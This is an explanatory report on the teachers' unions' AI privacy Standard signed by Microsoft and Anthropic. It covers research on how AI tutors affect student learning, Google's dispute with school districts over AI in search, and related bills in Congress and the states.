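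One of his objections concerns AI use at home, which no school contract can govern. He said AI companies hope students who use their products in class all day will keep using them at home, where there are probably no protections. A student who gets used to studying with a chatbot at school may well open a consumer one on the weekend, and the Standard does not cover her personal account.

### Michael Mulgrew: better terms, but not for younger children yet

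Mulgrew helped announce the Standard and still supports New York's moratorium. According to Gioino, he said the UFT did not believe AI use from kindergarten through eighth grade was appropriate "at this point in time". He wanted teachers to decide what suited each grade.

His argument for the Standard was mainly about what teachers can tell parents. He described a parent with two jobs who sees a teacher using AI and asks what is happening to her child's data. He said the teacher needs to be able to give her an assurance. This could still happen under the moratorium, because New York's teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. But the teacher could cite the Standard only if the city had adopted the terms and they covered the product she was using. She probably couldn't cite it if she had pasted the child's work into Copilot Chat.

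Mulgrew, one of the union leaders who presented the deal, evidently thinks that good privacy terms are necessary but not enough, which also partly answers Golin's worry about endorsement.

### Other teachers, and supporters of classroom AI

Two teachers who spoke to Sparks in May, before Microsoft signed, were wary of AI but didn't want to exclude it. Sari Beth Rosenberg, who teaches history at a New York City high school, tells her students that they don't have strong critical-thinking skills yet and never will if they rely on AI. But since students use it anyway, she agreed with Weingarten about working with the companies and thought schools should teach students how to use it.

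Leah Van Dassor, president of the teachers' union in St. Paul, Minnesota, welcomed tools that would make her job faster as long as people still made "the deep decisions". Her union had recently added language on AI to its labour contract. Such language could complement the Standard because a labour contract binds the district. For example, a contract could stop a principal from using AI to evaluate teachers, which the Standard does not do.

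Supporters of classroom AI have mostly criticized New York's moratorium rather than Microsoft's pledge. Kirkland (2026) challenged the moratorium in *AI moratorium is not protecting Black children*, published in the New York Amsterdam News, which serves the city's Black community. Neither side of that argument has much evidence, because it is still largely unknown whether AI narrows or widens gaps between groups of students.

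Erin Mote, who leads the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, has argued that technology is now a permanent part of schooling. In testimony to the Senate's education committee, Mote cited a survey in which 86% of students and 85% of teachers used generative AI for schoolwork. Other estimates are lower. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, cites a 2025 RAND survey in which 54% of middle and high school students had used AI for school. Either figure is a good argument for having a contract, because students are already giving AI companies their data, but the figures don't show that the tools work. The title of the report Mote cited links schools' embrace of AI to "increased risks to students".

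### What the Stanford review found

The most useful summary of the research on learning is a November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University. They looked for studies that could show cause and effect, mostly randomized trials, in which researchers decide by chance who gets an AI tool. Of the 868 papers added to Stanford's collection since the previous review, 32 met this standard, bringing the total to 52. Only five of the new studies of student tools took place in US schools, and the previous review had none.

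They concluded that students are more likely to learn from AI that explains unfamiliar material than from AI that does their assignments, though neither use improves learning consistently. Some US studies found gains that lasted up to a week, but nobody has yet shown that they last much longer. *AI is in nearly every classroom*, a commentary by Stanford education researchers, cites a similar finding from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries: students often produce better work with AI, but the improvement tends to disappear when they lose access to it.

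The review has little evidence on Clancy's concern about well-being. The relevant studies lasted a few weeks and tested apps and companions designed for emotional or social support with college students. Some of these tools improved students' resilience or social confidence, but those findings don't show how using an AI reading tutor every day affects a nine-year-old.

Judging by the review's summaries, none of the 52 studies tested Teach, the Study and Learn Agent or Reading Coach. So a district that wants to know whether these products help children learn has to rely on Microsoft's case studies, evidence about other tools, or a trial of its own.

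### Trials in which AI did harm or made no difference

The best-known warning comes from a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which about 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and others had a version that used guidance from teachers and withheld the answers. The ordinary chatbot improved students' practice grades, but those students then did 17% worse on an exam without it. Walker and colleagues report that the teacher-guided version reduced this effect.

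In a 2026 study, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at 3.2 million student interactions with ALEKS, an online math program that US schools and colleges use. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on text-based practice problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. When they later took supervised tests, their odds of getting the text-based problems right had fallen by about 25% relative to the graph problems. The researchers inferred chatbot use from this pattern rather than observing it directly, but it is hard to think of a better explanation.

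Those results are mostly about students getting answers from a chatbot. A 2026 trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues tested an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations on a mathematics practice platform, which is closer to what schools might buy. Among 6,997 US students in grades 6 to 8, those with the tutor worked more slowly, finished fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test. The tutor helped on one practised item, but only among students who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

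Teachers' use of AI can also affect students. In another 2026 trial, Sungu and colleagues gave teachers in Turkey a chatbot for one semester to help with lesson planning and other work. The teachers mainly used it to generate materials, which they revised very little. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them their teachers were using AI. Average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among students of lower-performing teachers.

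This finding complicates the policies in New York and Los Angeles, which restrict students' use of AI but let teachers keep using it. It is also relevant to Teach, Microsoft's tool for drafting lesson plans and quizzes. An earlier trial in England found that ChatGPT saved science teachers 25 minutes a week on preparation with no detectable loss in the quality of their plans, but a decent plan doesn't guarantee that students will be interested in the lesson.

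### Trials in which AI helped

Golin also claimed that there was "no evidence" that AI products were effective teaching tools for children, which goes too far. The strongest counterexample in Walker and colleagues' review is a 2026 trial in Sierra Leone by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, with 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their mathematics lessons. Students worked in pairs towards objectives their teacher had set, then discussed the work as a class.

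Their scores rose 0.258 standard deviations more than those of students who had ordinary lessons. That is enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to roughly the 60th, which is a lot for eight weeks. However, Google was testing its own product, and the students who were already better at mathematics gained more.

Some evidence from US schools is also favourable. Two 2025 studies by Schechter and colleagues covered about 4,800 sixth-graders, some of whom used Coursemojo, a reading and writing tool that asks questions and gives feedback as part of the normal curriculum. In one study, Coursemojo users scored about 8 points higher than other students on Tennessee's state test. In the other, they scored 10.5 points higher on Texas's state test, but there was no significant difference on a separate test. Neither study assigned students at random, so differences between the groups could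 explain some of the gain.

AI can also assist teachers and tutors instead of students. In a 2025 trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 US students, Wang and colleagues gave some tutors real-time suggestions from Tutor CoPilot, which is unrelated to Microsoft's Copilot. The suggestions raised students' mastery of lesson topics by 4 to 14 percentage points. Students of weaker tutors gained most, whereas in Sungu's trial students of weaker teachers lost most. One possible reason for the difference is that Tutor CoPilot gave tutors expert-like advice during a lesson, while the Turkish teachers had their chatbot produce materials for them.

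In several of the successful trials, a teacher or tutor stayed closely involved, which fits Spelhaug's remark that AI can hold students back without teachers' oversight. But the studies did not isolate that factor, and other plausible rules for AI tutoring have failed. For example, in a study of 199 US college students, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that students learned more when GPT-5 gave the answer and an explanation immediately than when it gave hints first, contrary to what many people assume. The fact that Study and Learn is meant to avoid simply giving the answer is therefore not enough to show that it improves learning.

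The evidence justifies Clancy's concern about learning, but it gives weaker support for keeping every product out of every grade for five years. Fairplay wants schools to use the pause to find out whether AI works. Unless the pause exempted trials, it would prevent much of the research that could answer that question.

### The note-taking study

Spelhaug defended AI as a tool for exploring course material and putting it in context, and Keierleber linked that defence to a study of note-taking. The study only partly supports Spelhaug, because students learned more when they took notes than when they relied on a chatbot.

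*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, describes an experiment with 405 students aged 14 and 15 at seven schools in England. Each student studied two short history passages, using only a chatbot to help understand one and taking notes on the other, with or without the chatbot. Three days later, the researchers tested what the students remembered and understood.

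Students did better on the passages they had taken notes on, whether or not they had also used the chatbot. Yet most preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it had helped them more. Walker and colleagues found the same mismatch in several other studies, so a district that judges a pilot by asking students whether they liked it could easily choose the wrong tool.

Eight of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft Research and the other four at Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which publishes textbooks and runs exams. Microsoft's involvement would be a stronger reason for doubt if the results had favored the chatbot. The researchers also registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

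The study had no group that only read the text, so it can't show whether the chatbot was better or worse than no help at all. Kreijkes and colleagues explain that they could not recruit enough students for another group and did not want to tire the ones they had. The study also used a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. A newer model would probably explain the passages better, but it might leave students with even less to work out for themselves.

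The evidence for Spelhaug's view comes mainly from students' comments. Many said the chatbot made difficult material more accessible, and the researchers suggest it may help with initial understanding and interest. In their Schools Week article about the experiment, *Note-taking is still king but can AI help kids understand context*, they argued for technologies that enrich learning rather than replace it. For example, a student might ask a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar term and then write her own notes. The Standard allows this, but it also allows her to have the chatbot write the notes.

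### Can the Academy police a company that funds it?

The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) makes the independence objection most bluntly. Renae Cassimeda points out in it that Microsoft provides $12.5 million of the Academy's $23 million budget. She also writes that the union's members didn't vote on the agreement or have any say in it. The agreement bans using AI to grade, discipline or monitor students, and she writes that these bans discipline teachers and "impose nothing on Microsoft".

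The site is hostile to union leaders in general, and some of its criticism is overstated. For instance, Microsoft does have to allow human review of decisions about grades and discipline. But the conflict of interest is real. The Academy's funding runs for five years, until 2030, and it may want more money from Microsoft after that. If Microsoft broke the agreement before then, the Academy would have to decide whether to publicly shame its largest funder.

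The funding also serves Microsoft's commercial interests. The grant is part of a $4 billion programme in which the company gives its AI tools to teachers and students, according to Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025). The Independent reported that paying for teacher training gives technology companies a significant foothold in schools.

Some critics had doubted the AFT's independence before the Standard existed. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25 (2025)* traces the union's ties to technology companies to a 2022 agreement with NewsGuard, whose software rates the reliability of news sites. Teachers and students got free access but had to install a browser extension that, according to the compilation, gave the company access to their browsing data. Two members of an AFT affiliate at the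 University of California publicly opposed the deal. *An Uncomfortable Union*, an essay by critics of screens in schools, criticized the AFT for signing a letter to senators that defended schools' "carefully curated" use of technology. A few weeks later, however, Weingarten called for a ban on screens in the youngest grades, which is some evidence that technology companies do not control the union.

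Weingarten's main reply, as she told Sparks in May, is that the companies have "kept their promises" not to influence the training curriculum. Fortune reported that the unions own the intellectual property in the training materials, which gives them some control over the content. In an October 2025 email to members, the AFT acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about technology companies' role in education and said that educators had helped design the curriculum and test the tools. Weingarten has also openly acknowledged that the companies had plenty of money and schools did not.

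This is a good answer to the charge that Microsoft shapes what the Academy teaches. It does not show that the Academy would enforce a contract against Microsoft, which it has not yet had to do in public.

In May, Weingarten also complained that the companies had been slow to sign up to the Academy's "gold standards" on safety and privacy because they would have to change their products. This suggests that the Academy was willing to press its funders and that the standards would place real demands on them. Microsoft signed a little over three months later, but the Academy had been running on the companies' money for 14 months before any of them accepted its standards. In an interview on the day of the announcement, transcribed in Grabien's *Randi Weingarten Details Agreement with Microsoft*, she said that assuring parents and teachers about data had been part of the plan for the Academy.

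The AFT itself came close to conceding the principle in May, when it called on the federal government to develop AI safety research and teacher training that are independent of AI developers. The Academy is not independent in this sense, because it depends on three of those developers.

The Academy could answer some of these doubts without giving up the money. Each year it could announce whether it had asked Microsoft for the signed statement on training and whether it had received it. It could also publish how many complaints it had raised with the company and how long each took to resolve. Districts would then have some evidence of how the Academy treats its largest funder.

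## Have other companies and lawmakers followed?

Anthropic has signed the Standard for a product that only school staff may use. OpenAI said in September that it was discussing an agreement, but nobody had reported a signature by early December. Google, the largest supplier of technology to US schools, has not joined and is in a dispute with districts over whether students can use its search engine without AI. Congress has not made the Standard's main terms compulsory, and new state laws on AI in education only partly overlap with them.

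### Anthropic's agreement

According to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026), the AFT and the UFT announced Anthropic's agreement on 10 November, and it took effect the same day. The AFT's own web page is dated 9 November.

Anthropic's signed copy of the agreement, from the National Academy for AI Instruction, requires the company to comply with all ten principles. The unions summarized them as three, on the use of data, safeguards in the products and information for families. The agreement's definitions of Covered Data and educational products are essentially the same as those in Microsoft's, and it has the same two-year term.

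The main difference from Microsoft's commitments is the product covered. The agreement applies to Claude for Teachers, which Anthropic launched in July and offers free to verified K-12 educators, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026). Anthropic does not allow anyone under 18 to use Claude, so the Standard's rules on companion features and age settings matter less here than they do for Microsoft. The data rules still matter because a teacher might paste in a student's essay or ask for help with an email about the student's behaviour.

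Anthropic had already made some of these promises. On its *Claude for Teachers* product page, the company promises never to train its models on teachers' conversations and offers a data agreement for K-12 schools. The Standard adds a ban on using the data to test models and gives the Academy and the AFT a right to enforce the terms.

Some teachers who use Claude may not get these protections. Teachers who signed up on their own accepted Anthropic's terms for individual teachers rather than an agreement with their school, so the Standard probably doesn't cover their accounts. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* describes a version that districts manage, in which the school or district holds the privacy agreement. Teachers who verified their accounts on its email domain move into the managed account. A district that wants the Standard to cover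 its staff should therefore adopt the managed version first.

It is also unclear whether districts have to ask for the terms. According to the AFT, the Standard "automatically applies" to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. But the signed text, like Microsoft's, applies the principles to customers who have "opted in" and requires the company to make the protections available on request within 90 days. If Anthropic's term began on 10 November, the deadline is 8 February 2027.

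Anthropic could settle the matter by writing the terms into its standard school contract. The Standard could then soon protect staff in the "thousands" of schools that the AFT mentions. Microsoft, by comparison, had only about two dozen interested districts in early December. A district that doesn't see the terms in its own agreement should ask for them.

### OpenAI's talks with the union

In September, Weingarten told Gioino that OpenAI and Anthropic had both "expressed willingness to do this kind of agreement" and that she hoped they would sign soon. OpenAI confirmed it was discussing a pact with the union, according to Euronews' *Microsoft introduces AI guardrails for US schools amid growing backlash* (2026).

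Anthropic signed within about two months and was the only company Keierleber named on 2 December as having joined Microsoft. OpenAI is now the only one of the Academy's three corporate funders without a reported agreement. That doesn't mean it has refused, since Microsoft itself took more than a year after the Academy opened to accept its standards.

ChatGPT is the chatbot that American teenagers use most, but the Standard excludes personal accounts. If OpenAI signed it, a student who used a personal account to ask ChatGPT for help at home would gain no protection. The Standard would probably cover ChatGPT for Teachers, OpenAI's version for school staff, if they used it under a district's agreement.

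### Google's warning about search

Google supplies Chromebooks, the most widely used student laptops, as well as Google Docs and Google Classroom, where teachers assign and collect work. Chromebooks are in about 80% of US classrooms, according to a lawsuit described in ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026).

In August, Google said it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many K-12 students who use Google Classroom. New York City and Los Angeles restricted students' use of AI a few weeks later. In early November, Google partly reversed its decision and said it would turn off Gemini and all its search tools by default for K-12 schools and let administrators turn on the ones they wanted. LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* gives the change's start date as January.

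Turning a tool off by default is a real concession and is stricter than the Standard, which lets a company leave most features on unless the district objects. But schools cannot turn on search without AI. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told The New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated" and that students in schools that ban AI "will not have access to search". *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) notes that Google's blog post did not state this condition explicitly.

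The dispute is mostly about AI Overview, the summary that Google shows with many search results. A student who searches for the causes of the First World War may get an answer without opening a website. Google also has AI Mode, which lets the student chat with a chatbot. A district that wants to keep students away from both would have to give up Google Search or find its own way to block the AI features.

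### Google's account

Google presents the change as giving schools more choice. It says AI Overview cannot be separated from search. The company is piloting a "guided learning" tool for search rather than a version without AI. The tool would take students through a problem in steps. Google says it shares parents' concern about students using AI to "shortcut learning".

Technical limits alone probably don't explain the claim that search and AI cannot be separated. Los Angeles has removed the summaries from students' screens, and Ortutay and colleagues mention published reports that Fairfax County, Virginia, developed plug-ins to do the same. Hiding the summaries doesn't remove all AI from the search engine, and Google could have good reasons not to maintain two versions, but the districts object mostly to the summaries.

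Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition against the policy, asking the company to let schools turn off AI features without losing search. They complained that reporting on the decision made Google "look like we're punishing schools for not using AI".

Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* rates the AI features in Google Search an "Unacceptable Risk". In its tests, the features completed all 180 homework assignments and failed in all five categories of severe harm, which included missing signs of suicide risk. Google replied that the testers had used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries", according to PBS News' *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*.

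That reply may be fair for the tests of severe harm, where results depend heavily on how the queries are worded. It is less convincing for homework, since students can type in the assignment exactly as their teacher wrote it.

### Los Angeles blocks the summaries

Los Angeles Unified at first said only that it was reviewing Google's announcement, as Yu (2026) reported in *How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate?* On 13 November the school board's AI committee met, and several members of Schools Beyond Screens, the parents' group behind the earlier restrictions, spoke. Kelly Gonez, a member of the school board, called Google's announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage", according to Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*

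By the following Monday, AI Overview had disappeared from searches on the district's student devices. The district didn't announce the change but confirmed it after parents sent the group videos of their children's screens. It called the suspension temporary and said it wanted to make sure students' experiences were "age-appropriate and safe". It probably used another company's software to block AI Overview. The district had already disabled AI Mode for students at the start of the school year.

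The workaround lets Los Angeles keep both its AI restrictions and Google Search, but it may not last. Google could change its search pages in a way that stops the filter from working, or could cut off search in January for schools that have not accepted AI. Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer, told the committee that the district could "change the default search engine literally overnight."

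He is probably right about search. Replacing the laptops, the shared documents and the system teachers use to collect homework would take much longer. A district's threat to leave Google is therefore credible for search, the product in dispute, but weaker for Google's other products.

### The Democrats' letter and the parents' lawsuit

At the start of December, 39 Democrats in Washington, among them Representatives Pramila Jayapal, Becca Balint and Greg Casar, called on the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department to investigate Google. They alleged in a letter that Google appears to be "using its dominance as a search engine to coerce schools" into accepting its AI, which would give it an advantage over companies that sell competing tutoring software. Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026) reports that they also raised concerns about students' safety.

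US antitrust law can stop a company with a dominant product from forcing customers to take a second product with it. Google could argue that search and its AI summaries are one product, so its technical claim that they cannot be separated may also matter legally. The letter does not require either agency to act.

The lawmakers also accuse Google of treating students "as guinea pigs", because it is still refining Guided Learning. The accusation is only partly fair, because Google tested the Gemini feature of the same name in the Sierra Leone trial, with good results. But teachers directed those lessons, which is different from a student finding the tool on a search page.

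Parents from eight states filed a class action against Google on 1 December in a federal court in Marshall, Texas. They are asking for an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products and are not seeking money. Google said it would review the claims and that it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms, including access to it.

Some Republicans are concerned too. In October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked Google to explain its research on AI risks in schools, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026).

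### What Google's absence means for the Standard

The Standard binds only the companies that sign it. A district that relies on Chromebooks and Google Classroom can adopt Microsoft's terms without gaining new protection for most of its students' digital work. Euronews reported that, as of September, Google had not said whether it would offer similar protections.

The AFT also has less influence over Google than over the companies that have signed. Google is not one of the Academy's founding partners, and it has not joined the agreement, so the union cannot revoke its participation. Competition might help if districts started choosing suppliers based on their privacy terms. But leaving Google is costly, so better terms from Microsoft may not persuade many districts to switch.

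Google's signature would not settle the current dispute either. The Standard excludes general-purpose search products, so it would not cover Google Search, just as it does not cover Microsoft's Bing. Gemini would raise the same question as Copilot Chat because Google offers it to the public as well as to schools. A tool Google built specifically for Classroom would be much more likely to qualify.

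The exclusion matters for data as well as for AI summaries. Common Sense Media reports that Google is introducing a setting for personalized recommendations and search history that is on unless users or schools opt out. According to Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*, administrators can control Google Search history by turning off access to the search service. By contrast, the Standard requires educational products to let users turn off memory and keep using the product.

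The Standard's text is public, so without waiting for Google to join, districts can ask it to accept the same terms in their own agreements, with search expressly included. Google can refuse, but a request from Los Angeles or New York would be hard to ignore, and a group of districts could ask together.

### Bills in Congress

Weingarten told Modan that she hoped the safeguards would one day be "embedded in law". A law could bind Google without its consent and protect students whose districts never ask for better terms. Microsoft would also benefit, because Google, its largest competitor in schools, would have to follow the same rules.

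The best-known federal proposal, the Kids Online Safety Act, would give platforms used by minors a broader duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps against certain harms. The Senate passed it in 2024, but Gioino reported in September that it had stalled after its reintroduction in 2025. It goes further than the Standard because it would cover services that children use at home. It would not replace the ban on AI training, because it mainly addresses harm to young users rather than what companies do with school records.

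Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act is closer to Principle 4. As introduced in October 2025, it would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require chatbot providers to check users' ages. The bill would make part of the Standard's companion ban a legal requirement and extend it to consumer services, where teenagers find most of their AI companions. It would not protect adults, while the Standard's ban also covers teachers.

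PBS News reported in July that Congress was expected to take up other bills on children's safe use of AI, including measures to improve AI literacy. Teaching AI literacy would not require companies to follow any of the Standard's limits. In November, Weingarten still complained of an "almost total absence of federal and state AI regulation".

### State measures

States have been more active, though many of their new laws set rules for schools rather than software companies. The table compares the main types of measures with the Standard.

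| Measure | Status | Compared with the Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Kids Online Safety Act | Passed the Senate in 2024; stalled as of September 2026 | Goes further on consumer platforms |
| GUARD Act | Introduced in October 2025 | Would make the companion ban compulsory for minors, including outside school |
| State rules on parental notice and opt-outs | States were pursuing them in July 2026 | Go further on parents' choice |
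| Idaho's law on AI in schools | Passed in 2026 | Makes districts adopt policies, but does not bind companies to the ten principles |
| Maryland's law on AI guidance | Passed in 2026 | Gives the state education department duties, not companies |
| State bills to ban AI or chatbots from classrooms | Considered in 2026 | Would go much further, by removing the products |

PBS News reported that states had pursued laws requiring schools or companies to tell parents about certain uses of AI and letting parents opt out. These laws would fill one of the Standard's clearest gaps, its lack of an opt-out for teenagers' parents. Parents could refuse an AI product even if the district had approved it and Microsoft had kept every promise. The school would then need to give their child another way to do the work.

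Idaho's approach could spread the Standard indirectly. Districts there must follow a state framework, and if it required them to buy only products that met the Standard's terms, companies would have to accept those terms or lose sales across the state. That would reach Google sooner than waiting for Congress, but the state would have to include search and other general-purpose products, which the Standard leaves out.
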